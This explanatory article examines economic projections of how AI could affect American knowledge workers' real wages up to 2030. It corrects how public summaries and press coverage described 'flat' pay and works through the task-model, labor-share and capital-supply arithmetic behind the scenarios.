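# Will AI hold knowledge workers' wages flat? How to judge the projections and their treatment of inflation

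## What "flat wages" can mean

Economists who project AI's effect on pay start by guessing how much work AI will be able to do by a given year, how widely employers will use it and how much it will save them. They put those guesses into a model of the economy to calculate output, jobs and wages. The results differ enormously. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity span orders of magnitude, and that forecasts of its effect on employment range from negligible to catastrophic.

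Their own working paper came out in September 2026 from the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company that makes and sells the AI system Claude. It covers the United States up to the start of 2030 in three scenarios (modest, substantial and extreme), and the economists don't assign probabilities to them. The claim about flat pay comes from the substantial scenario, in which the American economy is 8.3 percent larger at the start of 2030 than it would have been without AI, yet according to the project's public web page the wages of knowledge workers "don't rise".

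The economists' own numbers don't imply three and a half years without a raise, though a knowledge worker who reads that phrase may well expect it. Explaining the difference requires a few terms.

### The basic terms

In this debate, knowledge workers are people in management, professional, sales and office jobs. Korinek and colleagues call these jobs the cognitive occupations and define them as twelve of the 22 major groups in the US government's job classification. The twelve groups include managers, lawyers, engineers, teachers, health professionals, sales staff and office clerks, and they made up 62.4 percent of American workers in 2025. The other ten include construction workers, drivers, cooks, cleaners, care aides and factory workers.

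A nominal wage is the amount of money on the payslip. A real wage shows what that money can buy. It is the nominal wage divided by a price index, which measures the average price of a stated basket of goods and services. If the nominal wage and the price of the basket both rise 3 percent in a year, the real wage stays flat. Employers seldom cut nominal pay, but real pay can fall quickly without cuts. Korinek and colleagues point out that American real wages fell by several percent within two years during the inflation of 2021–23 because raises lagged behind prices.

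Productivity is output per hour or per worker. Economists also use total factor productivity, which accounts for the machines, buildings and software people work with. It grows when output rises by more than the increases in labor and capital can explain.

The no-AI path is the course that wages or output would have taken without AI. Nobody can observe it, so anyone who uses it has to assume it. Korinek and colleagues assume that total factor productivity keeps growing at 1 percent a year, about its postwar pace. In their model this growth makes labor more effective, and labor earns 60 percent of national income, so without AI, output per worker and real wages both grow by 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, percent a year. Labor force growth adds 0.33 percentage points, which brings the growth of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year) to 2 percent.

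### Why economists expect pay to follow productivity

The usual argument is that competition between employers ties pay to what workers add to a firm's income. If a worker adds $60 an hour and earns $40, a rival firm can profit by offering $45. Employers keep bidding until pay comes close to what the worker adds. When better tools raise that amount, the same bidding raises pay.

In standard models, Korinek and colleagues explain, the owners of the tools cannot keep the gain in the long run because people can always build more machines. An unusually high return on machines attracts investment until the return falls back to normal, and by then the whole productivity gain has gone to wages. But building takes time, so for the few years to 2030 the economists assume that capital adjusts more slowly and that its owners keep part of the gain.

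Pay and productivity are also linked by accounting, however competitive the labor market is. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers. If AI raises output per worker by 10 percent, the average wage can stay flat only if the labor share drops from 60 percent to about 54.5 percent. That drop is roughly as large as the whole decline in the American labor share over the four decades after 1980, and it would have to happen in a few years. So anyone who claims that output will soar while *everyone's* pay stays flat is also claiming a historic shift of income toward capital, and should say so. A claim about knowledge workers alone doesn't require as large a shift, since their pay can stay flat while electricians' pay rises.

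### "Don't rise" and the chart beside it

Anthropic's public page, *What will our economic future look like?*, lets visitors enter their own expectations about AI and see the resulting economy. It also describes the three scenarios. In the modest scenario, AI has about the same effect as the internet. In the substantial scenario, AI could do half of all knowledge work by 2030, most of it autonomously, but employers still have people do most of that work. In the extreme scenario, AI outperforms people at the vast majority of knowledge tasks and creates almost no new ones for them.

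Anthropic writes in its summary that knowledge workers' wages "don't rise" in the substantial scenario, and in its discussion of wages that they are "essentially flat." In its discussion of capital's share, it writes that these wages "stagnate or decline" in the two larger scenarios taken together. Most people would understand this to mean that knowledge workers will earn in 2030 about what they earn now, or less.

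The wage chart on the same page instead shows wages as "percent above the same economy without AI". Zero on that chart means pay that has kept up with the no-AI path, which itself rises. In the working paper's substantial scenario, the wage in cognitive occupations is 0.3 percent below the no-AI path at the start of 2030. A wage on the no-AI path grows by 1.67 percent a year, or 6.0 percent over the three and a half years from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, so the real wage of knowledge workers is still about 5.7 percent higher than in mid-2026. The word "flat" may have come from the chart, where it fairly describes a line that stays close to zero, but it is a poor description of pay that rises.

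This conversion treats wages in mid-2026 as if AI had not yet affected them. That is close enough, because AI performs only 1.4 percent of the economy's tasks in the model at that date (it can affect 14 percent of them, and people use it on a tenth of those). The wages are also real, since the model contains no inflation and the economists count pay in units of what the economy produces. How well those units match what a household buys is a separate question about which price index to use.

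The paper's wording is more careful. Korinek and colleagues write in their introduction that "cognitive wages grow more slowly than they would without AI", which matches the substantial scenario. They say this of all three scenarios, but it does not fit their own figure for the modest one, where wages are 0.4 percent above the path without AI. The table below gives their wage figures for the start of 2030, followed by the same figures converted into changes since mid-2026.

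| Real wages at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge workers, against the no-AI path | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| All other workers, against the no-AI path | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Average wage, against the no-AI path | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Knowledge workers, since mid-2026 | about +6% | about +6% | about −6% |
| All other workers, since mid-2026 | about +7% | about +12% | about +42% |
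| Average wage, since mid-2026 | about +7% | about +8% | about +16% |

For knowledge workers, the modest and substantial scenarios are nearly the same. Their projected wages, 0.4 percent above the no-AI path and 0.3 percent below it, differ by about five months of ordinary wage growth. A modest change in the assumptions, such as how quickly employers adjust pay, is enough to move the lower figure above the path. The two scenarios differ mainly in the pay of all other workers, shown in the other line of the table. The economists also surveyed American adults about AI and ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was a knowledge-worker wage 0.6 percent above the no-AI path, and the middle half of the results ranged from 2 percent below it to 7 percent above.

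Anthropic's wording for the extreme scenario has the same problem. It writes that knowledge workers' wages "fall by more than 10% by 2030". The figure behind this is 11.5 percent, which is again the gap from the no-AI path. Compared with mid-2026, wages fall about 6 percent. Korinek and colleagues describe pay at that point as "slightly lower" than in mid-2026, based on no-AI wage growth of "around 2 percent" a year. That rounds up their figure of 1.67 percent, and with a full 2 percent the fall would be 5 percent. Anthropic's public page therefore makes both scenarios sound worse than they are in the model. It implies no raise in the good one, where the model has one, and almost doubles the fall in the extreme one.

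Anthropic presents output more clearly than wages. It gives GDP in 2030 both as a percentage above the no-AI economy and in dollars, $36.3 trillion in the substantial scenario, and notes that the dollars are at 2025 prices. A visitor can compare that with today's figure of a little over $30 trillion and see growth. It gives wages only as a percentage, without a dollar figure that would show pay going up.

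### What the press kept

Most journalists who covered the release repeated the public wording without the comparison. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, wrote in Fortune that in the substantial scenario knowledge workers' wages "stall" while everyone else sees gains. 葛 (2026), in *程序员转行电工？* ("Programmers become electricians?"), wrote in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that growth in knowledge workers' pay tends toward stagnation.

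Omitting the baseline for wages does the most harm when an article reports output and pay together. In Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030*, GDP in the substantial scenario is 8.3 percent "higher than it would have been without AI". The next sentence describes knowledge workers' wages as "essentially flat" without saying what they are flat against. Both sentences appear under a heading about an economy that booms while "your paycheck" does not. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* also pairs GDP above the level "projected without AI" with wages that are "broadly flat", and it opens by describing a country that could grow richer "without delivering better pay" to knowledge workers.

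Readers of either article compare growth relative to a hypothetical economy without AI with growth relative to today's economy, which gives the wrong contrast. Compared with the no-AI path, output is 8.3 percent higher and knowledge workers' pay is 0.3 percent lower. Compared with mid-2026, output is roughly 15 percent higher and their pay is about 6 percent higher. The coverage correctly reported the serious finding that AI adds nothing to their pay, or slightly lowers it, in a much richer economy. But the claim of "no better pay" is false on the paper's own figures, because pay still rises from its mid-2026 level.

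Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* shows that even a short news item can state its baseline. It compares GDP with what it would be in an economy without AI. It does the same for labor income in the extreme scenario, where the total pay of all workers is the same as it would have been without AI. It gives no figure for knowledge workers' wages.

### One salary worked through

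Suppose a knowledge worker earns $100,000 in mid-2026 and prices rise by 2.5 percent a year. After three and a half years, prices would be 9.0 percent higher, since 1.025 to the power of 3.5 is 1.090.

If the salary is flat in dollars, the worker still gets $100,000 at the start of 2030, which buys what about $91,700 ($100,000 ÷ 1.090) bought in mid-2026. If it is flat in purchasing power, it has to rise with prices, to about $109,000. If it follows the substantial scenario, the real salary grows by 6.0 percent, less the 0.3 percent, to about $105,700 in 2026 dollars. The worker then gets 1.090 times that, about $115,200.

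| Course of the salary | On the payslip at the start of 2030 | In mid-2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in dollars | $100,000 | $91,700 |
| Flat in purchasing power | $109,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.3 percent below the no-AI path (substantial scenario) | $115,200 | $105,700 |
| On the no-AI path | $115,600 | $106,000 |
| 11.5 percent below the no-AI path (extreme scenario) | $102,300 | $93,800 |

People use "flat wages" for all of the top three rows, though the highest and lowest differ by $14,000 a year in purchasing power. In the substantial scenario, the worker's raises average about 4.1 percent a year, compared with about 4.2 percent without AI. By 2030, that difference lowers annual pay by about $300 in 2026 dollars.

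In the extreme scenario, a worker has about $6,200 a year less purchasing power than in mid-2026, and about $12,200 less than they would have had without AI. Their salary still rises by about 0.6 percent a year in dollars, but prices rise faster. A worker who looked only at the dollar figure might well call this outcome flat. A salary that is literally flat in dollars, which is how many people would understand "flat wages", leaves the worker with even less purchasing power than the extreme scenario does ($91,700 against $93,800).

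The inflation rate here is an assumption. At 4 percent a year, the salary that is flat in dollars would be worth only about $87,200 in mid-2026 dollars. In the other rows, the payslip figures would be higher but the mid-2026 values would not change, because those rows start from a real wage and then add inflation. The $100,000 represents the pay of an average job. In the model, everyone in a group earns the same wage, but actual people also get raises for experience and promotion, so someone's own salary could rise quite steeply while the pay of the occupation did not change.

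### Questions to ask about any such claim

What "flat wages" means depends first on whether the wages are nominal or real. Projections from economic models are nearly always real, and many, including this one, don't model inflation. Pay budgets, union settlements and job advertisements are nearly always nominal. A model's real wage can't be compared directly with a reader's nominal salary unless one has been converted to match the other.

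The meaning of "flat" also depends on what the wage is compared with. A comparison with today shows whether pay will buy more than it does now. A comparison with the no-AI path isolates the effect of AI, which is what the economists wanted to know, so their choice is right for that purpose. But readers can't tell from that gap alone whether pay will buy more than it does now. They also need the growth rate assumed for wages without AI. If real wages without AI grew by just 0.5 percent a year instead of 1.67, a wage 0.3 percent below that path would be up only about 1.5 percent since mid-2026, and "essentially flat" would be nearly right in the ordinary sense.

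It also matters which workers the claim covers. The management theorist Peter Drucker coined "knowledge worker" in 1959, according to Tom's Guide, and the phrase suggests someone whose capital is expertise. The group in the model is much broader and includes shop assistants and filing clerks. It may also include people readers wouldn't expect. Anthropic names nurses and electricians as people whose jobs are "less exposed to AI", work that a displaced coder might move into. But the government classifies registered nurses as healthcare practitioners, a group that Korinek and colleagues count as cognitive. A nurse who relied on Anthropic's example would therefore look at the wrong line of the chart to see what the model implies for her pay.

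The wage figures cover only people who have jobs, so wages can be flat even when the group as a whole loses a lot of pay. In the substantial scenario, employment in the cognitive occupations is 3.9 percent lower than in mid-2026. The group's total pay is 4.6 percent below its no-AI path, although the wage is only 0.3 percent below. In the extreme scenario, the wage is 11.5 percent below the no-AI path and total pay is 31 percent below.

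The meaning of "flat" also depends on the date. "By 2030" in this project means the start of January 2030. Output grows by 15 percent a year in the extreme scenario, so mistaking this for the end of 2030 makes a large difference. Nearly all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, so ordinary raises in 2027 would be little evidence of which one is coming true. The economists also don't expect wages to have settled by January 2030. In their model, knowledge workers and everyone else earn the same wage again in the long run, and AI typically makes that wage higher. They end their projections at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid advances in robotics, which could bring AI into the manual work whose pay rises most in the table.

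## Working out how much of a productivity gain reaches the average wage

In the substantial scenario, output at the start of 2030 is 8.3 percent above the no-AI path, but the average wage is only 2.1 percent above it. Most of the extra income goes to the owners of capital, meaning machines, computers, software and buildings. Their share depends on how quickly the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues had to assume a value for this, and if it is low enough, the average wage ends up below the no-AI path.

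### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most projections of this kind start from a task model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic gives the example of a nurse who checks on patients, draws blood, charts vital signs and orders supplies. AI can help her draft discharge instructions, which economists call augmentation, or chart the vital signs without her, which they call automation. AI can't bathe a patient. It can also create work for her, such as checking how well an AI system triages patients. The economist Restrepo reviewed the research on task models and found wide qualitative support for their account of how automation displaces workers.

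Korinek and colleagues divide tasks further into instances. Reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one particular contract is an instance of it. At any given date some contracts go through an AI system and others don't. Labor or capital can perform each instance, employers choose whichever is cheaper, and AI lowers the cost of some instances. Five numbers describe AI in each scenario:

| Values for 2030 | Symbol | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
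|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | m | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Share of those tasks' instances done with AI | d | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Productivity gain on each such instance, in logarithms | a | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of these instances that AI does without a worker | ψ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks for people per automated task | ρ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

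The economists weight each task by the pay that goes to it, so m = 0.30 means AI can affect tasks that account for 30 percent of the country's pay. A gain of 0.45 in natural logarithms multiplies output per hour on the instance by e^0.45, or 1.57, which is equivalent to cutting the cost of the instance by 36 percent.

In the substantial scenario, m × d is 0.12, so AI is involved in 12 percent of all paid work. Multiplying that by a gives 0.054, the average gain across all paid work. Labor accounts for 60 percent of the economy's costs, so total factor productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.054 = 0.032, or 3.2 percent. This step uses Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity in proportion to that part's share of spending. The result is an approximation that works for small changes, and the model's exact solution is 2.9 percent.

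The automated share and the ratio of new tasks affect who receives the productivity gain, but this calculation of its size doesn't use them. A 36 percent saving adds the same amount to productivity whether a worker uses AI to achieve it or AI replaces the worker.

### Output, pay and the labor share

In logarithms, the accounting link between pay and output per worker becomes a sum:

wage growth = growth of output per worker + growth of the labor share

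This identity holds in every model and in actual data, so a reader can quickly check a projection that gives only two of the three numbers by calculating the third.

In the substantial scenario, the labor share falls from 60 to 56.1 percent of income, a proportional fall of 6.5 percent. Output is 8.3 percent higher than on the no-AI path, so workers' total pay is about 1.3 percent higher (1.083 × 0.935 ≈ 1.013), or 1.4 percent using unrounded figures. The average wage rises a bit more than total pay because it covers only people with jobs, and unemployment is 4.6 percent instead of 3.8 percent.

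| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, against the no-AI path | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total pay of all workers, against the no-AI path | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total income from capital, against the no-AI path | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Average wage of people with jobs, against the no-AI path | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |

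The gap between the average wage and total pay is much wider in the extreme scenario because unemployment is 11.9 percent. About 8 percent fewer people have jobs than without AI, and they share almost the same total pay, even though the economy is a third larger.

In the substantial scenario, workers receive about a tenth of the extra output and the owners of capital receive the rest. This split overstates the owners' gain, because they also had to pay for more capital. The capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would have been and each unit earns 4.6 percent more, which compounds to the 18.9 percent rise in capital income. Only the higher earnings per unit are a gain on capital that the owners would have had anyway.

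### Dividing the productivity gain

Separating the price of capital from the amount helps show how much of the gain reaches wages. The price is the rental rate, which is what a business pays for a year's use of capital. Korinek and colleagues set it at 11.5 percent of the capital's value in the case without AI. Of that, 5 percentage points cover wear and 6.5 are the owner's net return.

All income in the model goes to labor or to capital, so output equals the wage times the number of workers plus the rental rate times the amount of capital. Suppose better technology gets 3.2 percent more output from the same workers and the same capital. The extra income has to raise the wage, the rental rate or both, and the two rises, weighted by income shares, have to add up to the whole gain:

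0.6 × rise in the wage + 0.4 × rise in the rental rate ≈ 3.2 percent

Additional capital doesn't change this equation, because in a competitive market the extra output from one more machine just covers its rent. Dividing by 0.6 gives the wage equation:

rise in the wage ≈ m × d × a − (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × rise in the rental rate

If the rental rate didn't change, the wage would rise by 0.054 in logarithms, or 5.5 percent. In the substantial scenario, the rental rate is 4.6 percent higher by 2030, or 0.045 in logarithms, so capital's owners take 0.4 × 0.045 = 0.018 of the productivity gain. The exact gain is 0.029, which leaves 0.011 for labor and puts the wage 1.9 percent above its no-AI path. The approximate equation gives 2.4 percent because it uses a gain of 0.032. The 1.9 percent applies if displaced workers find new jobs at once. With unemployment, the average wage of people with jobs is 2.1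 percent above the no-AI path.

Workers therefore receive a little over a third of the productivity gain. The number of tasks they lose doesn't appear directly in the wage equation. It affects the average wage only by raising the demand for capital and, with it, the rental rate.

### Why the rental rate rises

At an unchanged rental rate, businesses in the substantial scenario would want about 17.2 percent more capital than they would without AI. Of that increase, 5.4 percentage points are the extra machines and buildings that a more productive economy ordinarily needs, and the other 11.8 come from automation.

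AI does 9 percent of labor's tasks without a worker (0.75 × 0.12), and people get new tasks equal to a quarter of those. The economists assume that businesses can't easily replace one kind of task with another, so spending on the automated tasks falls as they get cheaper. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.5, which means that when a task's relative price falls by 10 percent, businesses use only about 5 percent more of it. The new tasks cancel 25 percent of the shift toward capital and the lower spending cancels another 22.5 percent, leaving 52.5 percent. Dividing by capital's 40 percent share of income converts the remaining shift into a percentage of the capital stock, 0.525 × 0.09 ÷ 0.4 = 0.118, or 11.8 percent.

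In the paper's main runs, the elasticity of capital supply, ε, is 3, meaning that owners supply 3 percent more capital for every 1 percent rise in the rental rate. For the same rise, businesses cut the capital they use by 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 0.83, percent. Supply meets demand when the rental rate has risen by 17.2 ÷ (3 + 0.83), or about 4.5 percent. This raises the net return on capital from 6.5 to 7.0 percent a year, which is enough to take away nearly two-thirds of the wage gain.

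The same numbers account for the fall in the labor share. Moving tasks to capital lowers the share by about 6.8 percent after allowing for new tasks. Cheaper automated work raises the portion of total spending that goes to people's remaining tasks, which adds back 2.0 percent. More expensive capital lowers the share by 1.5 percent, because businesses can't easily use less of it. Together, these effects lower the share by 6.2 percent, from 60 to about 56.4, close to the exact figure of 56.1.

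### When automation cannot lower the average wage

If capital is plentiful, automation raises the average wage however many tasks it takes from workers. Suppose, for example, that a product sells for $100 and takes two hours of work at $30 an hour plus $40 of capital. A new method needs only half an hour of work and $70 of capital, so it costs $85. Businesses that adopt it make $15 on each unit, so they want to expand and need workers to do so. If they can get all the capital they want at the old price, competition for workers raises the wage until the profit is gone. By then the half hour costs $30, and the wage has doubled to $60 an hour.

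Suppose higher demand for machines raises the price of the same capital from $70 to $86. That leaves $14 for half an hour of work, or $28 an hour. The wage has fallen, although the new method is still cheaper than the old one.

The economist Herbert Simon published this argument, with the same exception, in 1965, according to Digitopoly's *An Old Result on Automation and Wages* (2019). At a constant interest rate, better technology can only raise real wages. It could lower them only if it needed so much more capital that capital became scarce and interest rates rose sharply.

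Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, reached the result independently and extended it to an economy with many goods and many kinds of workers. They show that new technology raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines and computers, get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they appear to have done in the data. In an earlier draft, Caselli and Manning (2017) prove that at least one kind of worker must gain even when this condition fails, and that all kinds must gain if people can move freely between occupations. But the draft also includes the possibility that most workers lose while the average wage rises and the labor share falls.

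In *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, Manning describes labor as the only input fixed in the long run, which is why productivity gains go to it.

The result rests on several assumptions, and Caselli and Manning work through what happens without each one. If another input became scarce, such as a rare earth needed to make robots, its owners could collect the gains. New technology might weaken competition and let businesses raise their mark-ups over cost. If machines could do everything people can do, labor would no longer be scarce, and both wages and prices would fall to zero in the model's steady state. A rising interest rate could also lower wages, but Caselli and Manning call this hypothetical because they see no clear reason why technology would raise it.

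Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, commented under Digitopoly's post that he and two colleagues were working on a model in which the result does not hold. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) explains why it can fail. In the paper's model, households build up wealth, but some lose it, for example when an investment fails or when someone dies without leaving an inheritance. Other households have to rebuild what is lost, and they save enough to support a larger capital stock only if the return stays higher. Automation therefore raises the return on capital permanently.

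They tested how much this matters by simulating the automation of 1980 to 2014. In the simulation, automated tasks become 30 percent cheaper, which raises productivity by only 2.5 percent, while capital's share of income rises from 34.5 to 43 percent. Output rises by 11 percent, and the return on capital rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent. The average wage is 3 percent lower in 2020 than it would otherwise have been and 1 percent lower in the long run. With unlimited capital, the same technology would have raised the average wage.

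Caselli and Manning also compare economies that have finished adjusting and leave out the transition, the only period a projection to 2030 covers. Anthropic's economists added the higher return to capital after outside reviewers of a draft raised the point.

### So-so automation

Scarce capital hurts wages most when automation saves little money. Suppose employees do a piece of work for $100 and software can do it for $95. The employer saves $5 and the employees lose $100 of paid work. If the software costs $30 instead, the employees still lose $100 of paid work, but the employer saves $70, and the extra income creates demand for labor elsewhere.

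In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo explain that automation moves tasks from labor to capital (the displacement effect) but also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for labor in the tasks people keep. They argue that the threat to workers comes from "so-so" technologies, which replace people but improve productivity only slightly, rather than from brilliant ones. Acemoglu's examples in Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* are self-checkout machines and automated phone menus. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

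The distinction matters a lot in the substantial scenario. If the gain on each instance were about 0.29 instead of 0.45, with everything else the same, the average wage in 2030 would be roughly what it would have been without AI. A gain of 0.29 still means that AI cuts the cost of an instance by 25 percent, compared with 36 percent for a gain of 0.45.

Employers will keep an instance of work automated only if the gain exceeds the rise in the price of capital relative to labor. Otherwise, it is cheaper to give the work back to a person. In the substantial scenario, the rental rate rises by only about 2.6 percent more than the wage, against a gain of 0.45, so no employer switches back. If automation saved only 2 or 3 percent, many would switch back.

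Korinek and colleagues describe a combination of settings that is much worse for workers in a footnote. They keep the reach, use and gain of the substantial scenario, but take automation, new tasks and the difficulty of finding new work from the extreme scenario, and let the capital stock grow by only 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental rate. Output is then 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, while workers' total pay falls by about 7 percent, an amount equal to 4.3 percent of output. Keeping knowledge workers' income at its no-AI level would take 84 percent of the economy's gain. State of AI's *Anthropic Modeled the Future AI Economy* (2026) calls this a hidden fourth scenario and points out that it doesn't need very capable AI. Korinek and colleagues don't treat it as one of their main scenarios, but all of its settings come from the range they considered.

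### The break-even supply of capital

The average wage rises if the productivity gain is larger than the part that capital's owners take. Substituting the rise in the rental rate into the wage equation gives the lowest elasticity of capital supply at which this happens:

break-even ε ≈ [0.4 − σ + ψ × ((1 − ρ) ÷ a − (1 − σ))] ÷ 0.6

For the substantial scenario:

[0.4 − 0.5 + 0.75 × (0.75 ÷ 0.45 − 0.5)] ÷ 0.6 = 0.775 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.3

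More automation raises the break-even point, while a larger gain per instance and more new tasks both lower it. The reach of AI and the extent of its use (m and d) cancel out, so to this approximation, wider adoption increases the size of the change in the average wage but doesn't affect its direction.

Korinek and colleagues reran their scenarios with other elasticities, so we can check the formula. In this table, the rows after the first come from their full model.

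| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage from the approximate equations, substantial | −0.9% | +2.4% | +3.8% | +5.5% |
| Average wage, substantial | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Output, substantial | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
| Labor share, substantial | 55.1% | 56.1% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| Average wage, extreme | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |

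The formula gives the correct sign at all four values in the substantial scenario, but it is somewhat too optimistic when capital is scarce. Solving the exact equations gives a break-even point of about 1.7. In the extreme scenario, the changes are too large for the approximation. It gives a break-even point just below 1, so it predicts a slight rise in the average wage at an elasticity of 1, while the full model predicts a fall of 9.2 percent. The exact break-even point in that scenario is about 2.1, not far below the value of 3 that the economists chose.

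Output depends much less on this assumption than wages do. In the substantial scenario, output is at least 6.4 percent higher at every elasticity in the table, while the change in the average wage ranges from a fall of 1.6 percent to a rise of 5.6 percent. The labor share is nearly the same in every run. It falls to 57 percent even with unlimited capital, when the average wage rises most, so a falling labor share is poor evidence that wages are falling.

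All of these wages are relative to the no-AI path. At an elasticity of 1, the average real wage in the substantial scenario is still about 4 percent higher than in mid-2026, while in the extreme scenario it is nearly 4 percent lower.

Anthropic's public page states that average wages rise across the three scenarios, without mentioning that this depends on the supply of capital. State of AI points out the omission and identifies the elasticity as the assumption that matters most. It says the average wage falls if the elasticity is halved, but the runs it quotes cut it to a third, from 3 to 1. Halving it to 1.5 would still put it below the break-even point in both larger scenarios, so the conclusion holds.

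### How quickly the economy can add capital

Korinek and colleagues started from the long-run figure that Moll and colleagues use, which converts to an elasticity of about 6, and halved it. They give two reasons for not going lower. Much of the capital that does automated knowledge work is computing equipment, which companies can build in a year or two. Companies can also raise the money for it worldwide, so it doesn't have to come from American savings. If the United States were a small country borrowing in a large world market, its supply of capital would be close to unlimited.

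These arguments don't cover all the capital needed in the model. In the substantial scenario, about a third of the extra demand for capital comes from a larger economy's general need for more equipment and buildings, much of which takes longer to build than a server. The model has only one kind of capital, so it doesn't separate computing equipment from the rest. The United States is also a large economy, and if other countries adopt AI at the same time, their businesses will compete for the same savings and chips.

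The evidence for a lower value is stronger. Moll and colleagues call their figure conservative because much of the evidence points to a less elastic supply. Their model also takes decades to reach its long run. They estimate that the return on American business capital rose by 1 to 2 percentage points between 1970 and 2020, while the return on safe assets fell. This is consistent with the supply of capital not keeping up with demand, though they acknowledge that higher mark-ups or lower taxes on capital would have similar effects. Korinek and colleagues concede that a value of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply.

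Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 times annual output, or around $117 trillion in 2030 without AI. The substantial scenario adds 13.8 percent, or about $16 trillion. Building that between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 would take about $4.6 trillion a year, roughly 14 percent of the country's output, on top of ordinary investment. Even at an elasticity of 1, the additional capital comes to about $11 trillion. Values between 1 and 3 therefore look easier to defend for 2030 than values of 6 or more. At those lower values, the average wage in the substantial scenario would be between slightly below the no-AI path and 2 percent above it.

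Korinek and colleagues probably make this range too pessimistic by leaving out improvements in the work that machines already did before 2024. Such improvements would raise output and support the labor share. If AI also made machines and computers cheaper relative to consumer goods, that would help wages in the way Caselli and Manning describe.

Another omission works in the opposite direction. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so faster growth normally raises the return they demand on savings. With the preferences that Moll and colleagues assume, each extra percentage point of lasting growth raises that return by about two points. In the substantial scenario, output is growing 3.4 points faster than normal by 2030, but the return has risen by only half a point. Korinek and colleagues write that including this link could raise the return substantially,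 and they plan to add it to a later version. Wages would then get a smaller part of the gain than in the current version, unless productivity also turned out higher.

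## Dividing the gain between knowledge workers and everyone else

In the substantial scenario, the average wage ends up above the no-AI path because knowledge workers lose 0.3 percent while everyone else gains 5.9 percent. Workers in the model are interchangeable, so the two groups' pay differs only because changing occupations takes time. If workers could switch overnight, everyone would earn the same wage, 1.9 percent above the no-AI path.

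### Why other occupations need more people

AI doesn't make a construction worker any faster in this model. It makes designs and permits quicker to produce, to use Anthropic's example, so builders start more projects and need more people on site. Korinek and colleagues put this into one equation:

rise in other employment ≈ rise in output per worker − σ × rise in the wage

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is again 0.5. If workers can move freely between occupations, output per worker in the substantial scenario would be about 9 percent higher and the wage about 2 percent higher, so the other occupations would need about 8 percent more workers. AI doesn't change the size of the labor force, so those workers have to come from knowledge work, which is 1.66 times as large and would shrink by about 4.8 percent.

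By the start of 2030, the move out of knowledge work is only partly complete. A chart on Anthropic's page shows where workers end up, and its figures match the substantial scenario. Of every 100 workers, 62.2 were in knowledge work in 2026. In 2030, 59.7 are still there, 1.8 have moved to other work and 0.7 still need to move. Employers outside knowledge work therefore have roughly 2 percent fewer workers than they would hire at the common wage. When σ is 0.5, each 1 percent shortfall in workers raises pay by about 2 percent, so the shortage accounts for most of the 5.9 percent gain.

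### How easily one task replaces another

Suppose a contract review takes a lawyer an hour, and AI then helps lawyers work 57 percent faster, as in the substantial scenario. A review now takes 0.64 of an hour and, at the same hourly pay, costs 36 percent less. The lawyers' total hours then depend on how many more reviews clients buy.

| Elasticity (σ) | Reviews bought | Hours of lawyers' work |
|---|---|---|
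| 0.5 | 125 | 80 |
| 1 | 157 | 100 |
| 2 | 246 | 157 |

If the elasticity of demand for reviews is 0.5, half of the productivity gain, measured in logarithms, goes to more reviews and the other half reduces the labor needed. If it is above 1, the faster lawyers have more work than before. The same threshold applies within a single job. In the model in *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), a worker who gets better at a task spends more time on it only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is above 1.

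Korinek and colleagues take 0.5 from earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who relied on Anders Humlum's estimate for three broad groups of occupations. That estimate is weak evidence for a value applied to every task in the economy. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, though a recent paper by Jones and Tonetti assumes a value even lower than 0.5.

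The elasticity helps knowledge workers much less when AI does the task alone. If AI reviews the contracts, lawyers spend no time on them, however many reviews clients buy. In the substantial scenario, AI works alone in three-quarters of its uses. About nine-tenths of the shift out of knowledge work comes from these automated tasks, after subtracting new tasks, and a tenth comes from people working faster with AI.

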